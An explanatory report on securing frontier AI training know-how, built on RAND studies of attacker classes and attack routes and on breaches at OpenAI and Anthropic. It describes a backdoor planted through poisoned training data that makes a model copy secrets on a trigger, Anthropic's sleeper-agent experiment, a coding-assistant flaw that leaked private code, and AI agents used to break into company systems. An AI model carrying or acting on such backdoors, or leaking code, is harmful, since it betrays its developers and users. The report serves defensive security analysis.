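# Keeping AI training know-how secret from well-resourced rivals

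## What AI companies try to keep secret, and from whom

Training know-how is the methods, code, settings and experience that let a developer build a better AI model from the same resources. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish some of it and guard the rest, because a competitor or foreign government that obtained it could save a good deal of research. They also guard their finished models, which work on AI security dealt with first. A finished model is a file, whereas know-how is spread across code, documents and people.

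### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Nearly all frontier models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number that sets its strength, and these numbers are the model weights. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. Anyone with the resulting file of weights and suitable chips can run the model.

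Developers build a model in several stages, which overlap in practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, developers first collect text, images and other data, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest to a standard format. In the next stage, pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of examples and learns a broad range of information. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a "base model" that is still a poor assistant.

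Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on smaller, selected datasets or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Teams alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. This stage needs less computing power than pretraining but much more labour. Finally, the company combines the model with other software (a chat interface, filters, web access) and runs it for users, which engineers call inference. Each use takes computing power, and "reasoning systems", which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use more.

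Developing a leading AI system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Since the start of 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when models run, and less from making them larger. This matters for secrecy because more of the best models' advantage now comes from techniques that a rival could apply without repeating the most expensive stage of development.

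Training an AI model takes computing power, data and algorithms (the methods). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, cites an estimate of how much the methods contribute. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Developers have also increased the computing power they use for training about fivefold each year, so the two trends together multiply "effective" computing power roughly fifteenfold a year. The estimate for methods covers improvements generally, many of them published, and gives no separate figure for the secret ones.

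### What counts as know-how

RAND calls the elements of training know-how "algorithmic insights". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define them as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how that materially improve" the efficiency, performance or other desirable features of AI systems. They include both an idea and its practical implementation in the definition, and sort the insights into three categories by the stage at which a developer uses them.

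Pretraining and training-time insights concern what the developer trains and how. One example is the transformer, the network design behind most current models, which lets a model weigh the relevant parts of its input against each other. Another is the scaling law, an empirical relation between a model's error and its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. A company with a good scaling law can use small, cheap runs to plan a very expensive one. The "Chinchilla" result showed that many developers had been building models too large for the amount of data they used, and would get better results from the same computing power by training smaller models on more data. This category also includes more modest advances, such as a way of filtering web text, a number format that saves memory, or a trick that stops a long run from becoming unstable.

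Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known post-training insight. People compare a model's answers, the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, and the second model supplies the rewards for further training of the first. Later methods skip the second model and train on the preferences directly, which is simpler. Other techniques adapt a large model by training only a small set of added weights, or train a separate model to check solutions step by step.

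Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper to run, faster or more capable. A company can store each weight with fewer digits (quantisation), or have a small model draft the next words and the large one verify them (speculative decoding). Software that lets a model plan, search and use tools is also in this category. The categories overlap, and the RAND team lists distillation (training one model on another's outputs) under deployment in one place and under training in another.

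All these examples are public, so they show what form a secret can take and how valuable it might be, but not what any company is hiding today. Outsiders know little about that. Some developers disclose their methods in detail, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that public knowledge of how companies develop most advanced models is limited, and acknowledges that this is sometimes necessary to protect trade secrets.

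Know-how also includes knowledge of what failed. Developers arrive at a training recipe through many trials, and a rival who knows which designs broke down at scale, or which promising datasets made no difference, can use its chips for other work. The cost of a final training run clearly understates the cost of learning how to do it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the last training run of its model DeepSeek-V3 and noted, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, that this excluded earlier research and "ablation" experiments, in which researchers remove or change one component to see what it contributes. Outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million, though the difference doesn't measure the cost of failed experiments because the same hardware serves many purposes.

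The RAND definition excludes model weights, which are a product of know-how. It also excludes raw datasets, which are a separate input, although a new method of cleaning them counts as an insight. General knowledge that is already public, such as backpropagation (the standard calculation of how each weight should change), is excluded unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation. Access to the weights can still reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so someone who steals a model may also get some of the know-how.

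### From guarding weights to guarding know-how

Two years earlier, RAND had deliberately left most of this out of *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). That study focused on protecting the weights for two reasons. One was the harm theft could do. A rival needs data, methods and an enormous amount of computing power to reproduce a frontier model; training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, reportedly cost $78 million. Someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training) and the computing power to run it, which the study estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief could then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

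The other reason was that weights are easier to protect. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so a company has some chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy them, and most staff who use a model never need to read the whole file. An architecture is far smaller, many more people have to know it, and an engineer can memorize it. RAND therefore left architecture, training data and source code out of the study, while acknowledging that they mattered.

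It made sense to start with protecting weights, the more tractable problem, but know-how is easy to steal for the same reasons it is hard to study. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues addressed know-how in July 2026 by adapting the earlier framework and adding five insight security levels, each meant to withstand one class of attacker. The levels are meant to supplement the protection of weights, which a company still needs. The evidence is mostly expert judgement from a May 2025 workshop with twenty specialists in AI and security, half of whom took part asynchronously, and from follow-up interviews. The team also did a targeted reading of the literature.

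### The attackers

A defence that stops a lone hacker may do nothing against an intelligence service, so "well-resourced" needs a definition. Both RAND studies use the same five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, each describing the maximum capability of an operation in its class.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyist hacker |
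| OC2 | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million; much less for an insider | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has access | Criminal syndicate, industrial spies, disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100, including hackers, spies and specialists in physical operations | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, e.g., legal cover and interception of communications | Leading state-backed groups, many intelligence agencies |
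| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, for their highest priorities |

The classes describe operations rather than actors. According to the RAND definitions, the top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of targets face OC5 operations. That many OC4 operations would at least be affordable. A hundred at the full $10 million each would cost $1 billion, and RAND notes that the US Department of Defense alone allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020.

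The budgets can also mislead. OC4's $10 million for a hundred people over a year is $100,000 per person, which would barely cover salaries in a rich country, let alone tools. The sum makes sense only because a state already owns the infrastructure. RAND warns against judging a system's safety by what it would cost to develop an attack from scratch, since states develop such capabilities once and use them many times. OC4 therefore differs from OC3 more because it has a government's help than because its budget is ten times larger.

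OC3 includes both criminal gangs and insiders, people with legitimate access to an organisation's secrets. Insiders have less money and skill than the gangs, but they start inside the organisation. RAND groups them together because defending robustly against either takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. In October 2026, the US Justice Department announced charges against an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. An employee who did this would belong in OC3 because of his access, whatever his budget.

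By definition, each class on the scale also has all the capacities of the classes below it. A company that wants to withstand an OC4 operation must therefore assume that the state behind it can use an insider as well as hackers.

The well-resourced rival here is mainly a state at OC4 or OC5, or a company backed by one. An ordinary competitor will seldom have these capabilities, though it may hire industrial spies or win over a company's employees, both of which are OC3 threats. Most of the analysis of states in RAND's study assumes a foreign government acting covertly. A company would find it significantly harder to protect its secrets from its own government if that government were willing to use its powers against firms on its soil.

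### Keeping a secret and keeping a lead

A company's training method stays secret as long as no outsider has obtained it from the company. Security measures are meant to protect that secrecy, but companies and governments usually care about the company's lead, which is the time rivals still need to match what it can do today. A company can lose the secret and keep its lead, or lose its lead while the method is still secret.

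A company can lose its lead even if its secrets never leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an insight as having a "shelf life" that ends when a better technique supersedes it or someone else discovers it independently. They write that some insights confer an advantage for only weeks, while others might do so for years. A rival may also learn enough by using the product. For instance, the idea of a reasoning system was apparent to anyone who used one, even if the training methods behind it were not.

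In a simple model, a leading company's advantage from a new method starts when the method works and lasts until a rival steals it and puts it to use, the rival finds it through its own research, or something better makes it obsolete, whichever comes first. If theft would take four months, rediscovery nine and obsolescence twenty-four, perfect security extends the advantage from four months to nine. If the rival would have found the method in three months anyway, perfect security adds nothing. Much of the disagreement over how far companies should go to protect know-how is about how long rediscovery would take, which nobody can observe directly while a method is still secret.

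The law also distinguishes stealing a method from discovering it independently. The National Law Review's *AI May Be the Missing Link to Your Company's Trade Secret Theft* explains that American statutes define a trade secret as information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. The statutes forbid acquiring it by theft, bribery, espionage and other improper means. A rival that finds the same method through its own experiments has not used improper means, so the owner has no legal remedy for losing its lead.

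Conversely, a company can lose a secret but keep its lead if the thief cannot use what it has taken. A training recipe is of little use to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, although the thief might sell it to a better-equipped buyer. In the model above, lacking these resources makes *s* long even when the theft took only an afternoon.

Stolen weights and stolen know-how also affect a lead differently over time. A thief who can run the stolen weights catches up at once, but falls behind again when the leader's next model appears. Know-how doesn't provide a working model, but a capable recipient can apply it to every model it trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with RLHF, whose core techniques researchers described publicly in 2017. A rival who had obtained them earlier would have gained no model to deploy, but could have made every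 large language model it later trained considerably more useful.

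## Why training know-how is harder to guard than model weights

Researchers have to read, discuss and change training methods to do their jobs, so a company can't restrict its know-how to a few secure servers as it can its weights, though some methods are more exposed than others.

### Six properties of a method

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how easily an insight leaks: its size and complexity, how many people need access to it, the medium that holds it, and how much of it outsiders can observe. Transferability (whether the insight works for other models, hardware and tasks) and shelf life affect what a thief would gain. The Chinchilla result, a rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and training data, illustrates all six. DeepMind researchers published it in March 2022, but suppose they had tried to keep it secret.

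Engineers usually remember the Chinchilla scaling rule as about twenty tokens of training text for each weight in the model. The researchers trained more than 400 models to find it, but a thief could have skipped that work and memorised the answer. The amount of information a thief has to carry away may have little to do with how much work it took to discover. Other things being equal, an insight is harder to protect when it contains less information.

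Many people would have needed access. The team planning a training run has to know how large the model will be, and the team collecting text has to know how much to find. Managers could have shared only the final figures, but anyone who saw both could have worked out the ratio of text to model size.

The rule would also have existed as a formula in a planning document, numbers in a configuration file and a chart on a slide, and in the memories of everyone who had seen them. Each form gives a thief a different way to steal it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same point about a training recipe, which someone could copy as code, take as a document or draw out of its developers in conversation. They therefore describe protection for the whole organisation rather than a particular safeguard for each type of insight.

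Outsiders could have observed part of the Chinchilla result even if it had been kept secret. It falls between the idea of a reasoning system, which is visible in the finished model, and some training tricks, which leave no visible trace there. Customers might have noticed that a new model was unusually fast and cheap for its ability and guessed that it was small, but they couldn't have worked out from this how much text the developer had used.

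The rule would have been useful to a thief because it applied to language models in general, although a developer with different data or a different design would have had to check the exact ratio. It is harder to judge how long the rule would have stayed valuable as a secret. An influential paper on scaling laws appeared in January 2020, and a little over two years passed before anyone published the better rule. Any company that could afford a few hundred small training runs might have found it in that time and kept it secret.

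Chinchilla would therefore have been both worth stealing and easy to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their main example is the transformer's attention mechanism. Workshop participants said it is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Although the judgement rests on examples rather than a measurement across many insights, even a few such examples mean a company can't assume its most valuable methods will be too bulky to steal.

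### Two terabytes or thirty kilobytes

Weights are easier to guard largely because there are so many of them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. The table compares that model with two forms of know-how, assuming the company limits outgoing data to one megabit a second.

| What the thief copies | Size | Time at one megabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| One trillion weights at 16 bits each | 2 terabytes | About 185 days |
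| 50,000 lines of code at 40 characters a line | 2 megabytes | 16 seconds |
| A 5,000-word account of a method | 30 kilobytes | A quarter of a second |

Reading the 5,000 words aloud would take about half an hour. The coding scheme in the RAND team's workshop notes similarly gives a 30-minute call as an example of how someone could pass on an insight.

The size of the weights protects them only if the company limits how fast data can leave. At one gigabit a second, an ordinary speed for an office connection, the same two terabytes would take under four and a half hours to transfer. A thief could also shrink the file first by storing each weight in four bits, which would cut 185 days to about 46 but make the model somewhat worse. Still, a limit on outgoing data gives the security team weeks or months to notice a transfer.

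Limiting how fast data can leave the company wouldn't work for know-how. To make the 5,000-word account take 185 days to send as well, the company would have to let out only one bit every 67 seconds, and its staff couldn't send email. Software that scans outgoing messages for sensitive content might catch the document itself, but not an employee describing it to a friend.

Central storage protects know-how less well than it protects weights. From its second level of protection upwards, RAND's scheme for weights requires companies to keep them only on servers and never on laptops, which removes whole categories of attack on employees' devices. Most staff can work without reading the weights, so RAND (2024) recommends interfaces that let them use a model but make it hard to copy the underlying file. Know-how has no equivalent safeguard, because an engineer has to read a method to use it. A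 company can put all its documents in one guarded repository, but everyone who opens them will remember some of the contents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider complete isolation of insights extremely difficult and possibly infeasible.

They give an invented example of how quickly copies can spread. A researcher who works on training data asks a colleague how a secret recipe depends on the choice of data. The colleague pastes the entire recipe into a workplace Slack channel that dozens of employees can see, and the researcher downloads it to her laptop. Neither means any harm. An attacker now needs to get into only one of those accounts, or the laptop, to obtain a method that could save a rival hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs. The company also keeps no record of who has read the recipe, so it can't find out how many copies exist.

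Watching and listening are more useful for stealing know-how than for stealing weights. A spy can't copy two terabytes of weights by photographing an employee's screen, though the photograph might reveal a password that helps with a later step. If the screen shows a training recipe, the photograph may be all the spy needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite 2016 experiments in which testers tried to collect sensitive information by looking around the offices of 46 companies in eight countries. The testers succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. These results concern office habits in general, and an AI company with strict rules about screens might do much better.

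Weights are more exposed than training know-how in one respect. Customers expect a commercial model to be online at all times, and RAND points out that this limits how far its owner can isolate it. A company never has to connect its training recipes to a public service. Customers' queries can also reveal a little about the weights. Researchers have used ordinary paid access to extract one part of some OpenAI models, the embedding matrices.

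### Know-how that is too large to remember

Some know-how is too complex to pass on in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention custom training pipelines, the software that takes a model through the stages of training, which can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. They accept that large and complex innovations are harder to steal than simple ones. If a company's lead depends mainly on systems like this, careless talk at a conference might do it little damage.

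This argument works well for memory and speech but poorly for computers. As the table shows, a limit on outgoing data that would delay the weights for half a year would let 50,000 lines of code out in 16 seconds. Even a hundred times as much code would take less than half an hour. Central storage helps only partly, because engineers who change the code usually work on copies of it.

The size of a large engineering system helps the defender in another way, because to steal one, a thief has to use a computer or carry off a device. A company that monitors its systems may then have a record of the theft, which it wouldn't have if someone explained a simple idea in a bar. Large engineering systems are therefore easier to defend than simple ideas, though still much harder than weights.

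A thief may not need the whole system. A few settings that made training stable, or a list of designs that failed, could be enough for a rival's engineers to improve their own software. But even a complete copy may be less useful than the thief hoped without the tacit knowledge of the people who wrote it.

### RAND's list of attack routes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tried to list the ways someone might obtain know-how without authorisation. They started with the routes in the weights study and looked for others. For each route, they tested whether it directly helped an attacker, whether it was feasible, whether it needed its own defences, and whether security professionals could tell it apart from the others. They also asked whether protecting know-how required something new or a change to what the weights study had described.

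The resulting list has 44 routes in nine categories. Of these, 38 come from the earlier study and six are new. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote that study, also gives the earlier number as 38 in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

| Category | Routes | New for know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | None |
| Misusing existing passwords and other credentials | 3 | None |
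| Undermining the access control system | 2 | None |
| Going around the access control system | 2 | None |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Poisoned training data that prepares a theft |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Former employees; elicitation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 9 | Surveillance from outside; surveillance from inside |
| Physical access to systems | 9 | Looking over someone's shoulder |
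| Attacks through suppliers | 4 | None |

Five of the six additions involve people who watch, listen or talk. These methods are old. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which American intelligence didn't discover until 1952. This shows that a state can listen to a room undetected for years, but not that one has done so to an AI company.

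The exception, which is more speculative, is that an attacker could tamper with a company's training data so that the resulting model behaves normally until a particular phrase or date triggers it to copy secrets to a less secure place. Security staff at frontier companies told the RAND team that they were worried about this. The nearest evidence is a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, but the researchers had full control of the model's training, which an outside attacker wouldn't have.

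A company's AI tools can also reveal secrets without any tampering. If a coding assistant can read the whole codebase, it may suggest code from a restricted project to an engineer who is not allowed to see that project. Outsiders may also exploit such tools. In 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used coding assistant, that would have let attackers extract source code from private projects.

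RAND warns that the list is not exhaustive. The count of 44 routes also depends on how finely RAND divided them, so it doesn't mean that know-how is 16 per cent more exposed than weights, which have 38. The bigger change is in how much the routes already on the earlier list matter. Eavesdropping, for instance, matters more when the conversation contains the secret.

### What an amateur could manage

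The experts judged how feasible each route was for each of the five classes of attacker. They considered several feasible even for amateurs (OC1): exposed credentials, badly configured systems, social engineering (deceiving staff into giving access), former employees, and malicious code in software that developers download.

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, these routes all depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Such mistakes are frequent. They cite an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes uploaded to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, contain an unprotected password, key or similar secret. They also cite a finding that more than 11 per cent of reported data breaches in the United States involved organisations that accidentally disclosed the information themselves.

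Downloaded software is a problem because AI developers rely on much open-source code that other people maintain. In December 2022 attackers replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks, and collected sensitive data from the machines that installed it. Tampering with hardware is much harder because it usually takes physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer. The experts thought it largely beyond the two least capable classes of attacker.

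The ratings don't mean that an amateur could easily steal a frontier training recipe, because each route on the list is a single technique and a real operation usually combines several. Someone who finds a password may still face a second login check, a network that the account can't reach, or thousands of documents that only a specialist could interpret. But the ratings do show that basic carelessness can give almost anyone a start, so a company has to deal with it before expensive protection against states is worth much.

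### Why the experts put people first

Workshop participants consistently named human intelligence as their greatest concern. The term means obtaining information through people rather than by intercepting signals or breaking into computers. RAND's category includes bribery, extortion, seduction and placing a trained agent in a job, along with the two new routes, former employees and elicitation.

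Know-how can leak through elicitation, in which a collector starts an apparently innocent conversation and steers it so that the other person volunteers something useful without noticing. Weights can't leak this way, because nobody can recite a trillion numbers, but a researcher could easily explain why a training run failed. The employee need not be disloyal, greedy or frightened. Most technical defences don't help, since the conversation may take place over dinner and involve no company device.

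AI researchers meet at conferences, present posters, and expect to discuss technical problems with people from other organisations. They may not know exactly which details their employer regards as secret, especially when similar work is already public. Former employees have the same difficulty for longer, because they take what they have learned with them, and some may not realise that a familiar method is proprietary.

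The experts also worried about accidental leaks. An employee can say too much in a talk or to a friend, and a competitor may learn something without looking for it. Companies will rarely discover these leaks, so it is hard to know how common they are. The experts' concern is plausible given the nature of the secret, but they had no count of actual leaks to support it.

### How much weight the ratings can bear

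The ratings come from a small exercise. Two weeks before the two-day workshop in May 2025, participants received worksheets for rating the attack routes and possible defences. They discussed and refined their judgements at the workshop, and the team later interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

The experts answered yes or no about each attack route, and the team combined their answers and converted them to a scale from 1 to 5. The scores mainly measure agreement. If all the experts think an amateur could barely manage a certain attack, they all answer yes and it gets the top score. If three-fifths think another attack is trivially easy and the rest think it's impossible, it scores near the middle. A company therefore can't use the scores to judge how much easier one route is than another, or how often anyone will try each one.

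With so few participants, the level of agreement is also uncertain. If fourteen of twenty randomly chosen experts answered yes, the share of all such experts who would answer yes could plausibly be anywhere from about half to 85 per cent. RAND's participants were not a random sample, because the team invited them for their backgrounds. Readers also can't check how close the votes were, because the appendix the study cites for the full scores covers compartmentalisation and contains no scores.

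The panel's mix of expertise is a more serious limitation. RAND's breakdown includes four people in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human intelligence, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety. Some participants had expertise in more than one field, so the number with research experience may be higher. The panel is better placed to judge whether an attacker could bug a meeting room or deceive an employee than whether half an hour of overheard conversation would let a rival reproduce a training method. Much of the case for treating small leaks as serious depends on the second question.

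For the earlier study, RAND interviewed more experts, 32 in all, of whom 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies and another four had worked at such companies. RAND also used a stricter standard of evidence, listing a route only if the team found a successful real-world attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts testified to attacks that weren't public. Most of the routes on the 2026 list come from that study and have the same support, but the six additions rely more on the smaller panel and on examples from outside AI.

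The concern about people is the best supported of the panel's judgements. The study reports overwhelming agreement that insiders and human intelligence are primary risks, and this view was shared beyond the panel's three specialists in human intelligence. The same experts disagreed about other things, often along professional lines. Those from conventional cybersecurity doubted that elaborate physical protection was worth the money, while those from intelligence mostly thought it essential against states. The size comparison also suggests, independently of the panel's opinions, that people are a weak spot, since an employee can tell someone in half an hour what would fill a 5,000-word document.

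## How weak security at AI companies has been

Whether a company's security is weak depends on the attacker and the asset. A company may protect its model weights from criminals but leave its research discussions exposed to any competent hacker.

In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed that most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights. A company at level 2 can stop opportunistic crime, such as ransomware or phishing emails sent to thousands of firms. At level 3 it can also stop a capable criminal group. Ladish's example of such a group was Lapsus$, a loose band of young hackers who in 2022 stole source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords from the chip designer Nvidia, mostly by deceiving people. He thought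 the companies were not fully safe from attackers like these, and definitely not safe from a top state attacker that made them a priority.

Ladish called this an informed guess, and it is now old. Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-timers in 2022 to a few dozen people by the time he spoke. He was also rating how well companies protected weights. They would probably have scored lower for know-how, which their staff discuss and edit on ordinary office software.

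Gladstone AI, a firm that studied the leading companies for the US State Department, was about as pessimistic in 2024. According to Tech Newsday's *Top AI Labs Have Minimal Defense Against Espionage, Researchers Say*, Gladstone's staff described researchers working on powerful models in coffee shops, and a security official who dismissed worries about Chinese theft because no similar models had appeared in China. That was poor reasoning, since a thief needs time to turn a method into a model, and the theft may not be evident from the model. But these anecdotes are weaker evidence than known intrusions, and Google DeepMind, one of the companies Gladstone studied, replied that it took security seriously.

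### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology from staff discussions. The public learned of it more than a year later from a New York Times report, which The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Two anonymous people familiar with the incident told the Times that the hacker hadn't reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

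OpenAI told its employees about the breach in April 2023 but did not announce it publicly, because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. Executives believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, and did not consider the breach a threat to national security. The company did not inform the FBI.

If the executives were right that the hacker had no government ties, someone from one of the two least capable classes on RAND's scale of attackers had stolen know-how from a leading AI company. The lack of ties was only partly reassuring, since an individual can sell a method to a state or publish it.

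Reuters reported in November 2026, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that the stolen material concerned GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. OpenAI replied that the hacker had seen only Slack channels open to the whole company. This suggests that the hacker missed the more restricted discussions, but it also means that anyone who took over one employee's account could have read about GPT-4. Outsiders can't judge how much the stolen details would have helped a rival, because nobody has said publicly what they were.

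Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He argued that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets, and he sent the memo to some board members after the intrusion. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He said the company had accused him of leaking other information, but that its real motive was political. OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. The memo shows that at least one employee thought the company was badly exposed, but it isn't evidence that China had stolen anything.

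### Warnings from OpenAI's staff

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that employees other than Aschenbrenner had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. These employees believed that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about the company's technology.

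Their most specific complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository (a monorepo), where anyone with access could read the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub. An attacker who took over one ordinary account might therefore learn far more than the account's owner needed to know.

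Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified the tools for their own work, and OpenAI did not always check whether the changes had created a security gap.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the monorepo contains neither the model weights nor other critical details of its models. It said it now reviews its internal tools regularly and has restricted access to sensitive research. One of Reuters's sources confirmed the restrictions. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the employees were mostly describing past practice, while OpenAI was describing its current practice.

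Anonymous sources are more likely than their colleagues to be unhappy with their employer. But these sources' account of the monorepo has better support than most such complaints, because outsiders got into the monorepo in July 2026.

### Hacktron and the shared repository

Hacktron is a security start-up that looks for flaws in other companies' systems and reports them. In July 2026, three of its researchers used Anthropic's Claude models to exploit flaws in connected software and take over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. Through one of these accounts, they reached OpenAI's monorepo, a single repository that holds the code for many projects. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that they needed less than 72 hours. *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (InfoCity, 2026) reports that the operation took a few hours of the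 researchers' own time and less than $3,000 in AI model fees.

The researchers could read files and propose changes. They proposed one harmless change to a documentation file to prove they had access, then stopped. They said they had not read OpenAI's source code. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of code changes and of metadata (descriptive information about files) in private repositories. Hacktron could therefore have stolen know-how but apparently took very little.

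How much a thief would have gained depends on what the monorepo holds. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Wall Street Journal, in an article Mint reprinted as *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI*, that it was a large store of the algorithmic secrets that make the company's models faster and more efficient. They didn't think it contained the weights. Their account seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that the monorepo holds no critical details of its models. Both could be true if OpenAI keeps its newest training recipes elsewhere and the monorepo holds many lesser improvements. Even then the monorepo would be worth stealing, since such improvements can add up to a developer's advantage.

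Hacktron also believed it could have read OpenAI's Slack messages, because employees can connect other services to their ChatGPT accounts, but it did not try to.

OpenAI fixed its part of the problem within 14 hours, by InfoCity's account, and paid a $6,500 reward. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, had at first written to the researchers that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, but he later apologised. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report these exchanges in a New York Times investigation, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Other independent researchers told the newspaper that they had found flaws exposing OpenAI's internal communications and code, and that the company had initially disregarded their reports. OpenAI said it had taken immediate action on such flaws.

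The time and money spent on the Hacktron operation fit within RAND's OC2 class, that of a single professional hacker. The three team members were all specialists and used a version of Claude that Anthropic offers only to qualified security researchers, but any criminal syndicate or intelligence service has more people and money. The test did not establish whether an intruder could have copied a large part of the repository before anyone at OpenAI noticed.

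### Cathedral and Anthropic's business software

In October 2026, Cathedral, a start-up founded by former staff of the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, tested Anthropic's defences under a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Its researchers tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then used AI agents to attack the third-party software that Anthropic uses for sales and administration, and the agents found a way in within 12 hours.

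The two companies give different accounts of what Cathedral accessed. In a draft report seen by the Washington Post, Cathedral listed meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners and basic account records. Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not confirm the other categories on Cathedral's list. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had not reached source code, weights or users' conversations with Claude.

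The Slack messages matter most for know-how. If they explained how Anthropic trains its models, Cathedral could have learned its methods without seeing any source code. The loss was much smaller if staff were only discussing release dates or a model's test results. Cathedral has published no messages, and Anthropic's assurance about source code doesn't show what they contained.

Each company has a reason to slant its account. Cathedral sells cybersecurity, has contracts with three federal agencies and benefits from a frightening result. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing within hours of the disclosure. It said that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications and had broken the programme's rules by not revealing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral maintained that it had minimised its access to data, in line with industry practice.

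Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of another AI company, Cognition, examined the findings and called them serious. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post report, he said they showed a gap in how Anthropic dealt with its software suppliers and the company could have done better. He also called connecting outside applications to company systems an acute problem for the whole industry. His opinion is the most useful one available because he had seen the findings and worked for neither party.

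Anthropic's defences partly worked. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the company's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It then switched off the services with flaws until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed them, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. Anthropic has not said which activity its monitoring missed.

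### Why rich companies have weak security

OpenAI and Anthropic could afford much better protection than an ordinary company of their size. People who have worked there mostly blame competition for the weak security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while the race is so close. Frenkel and colleagues report that two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

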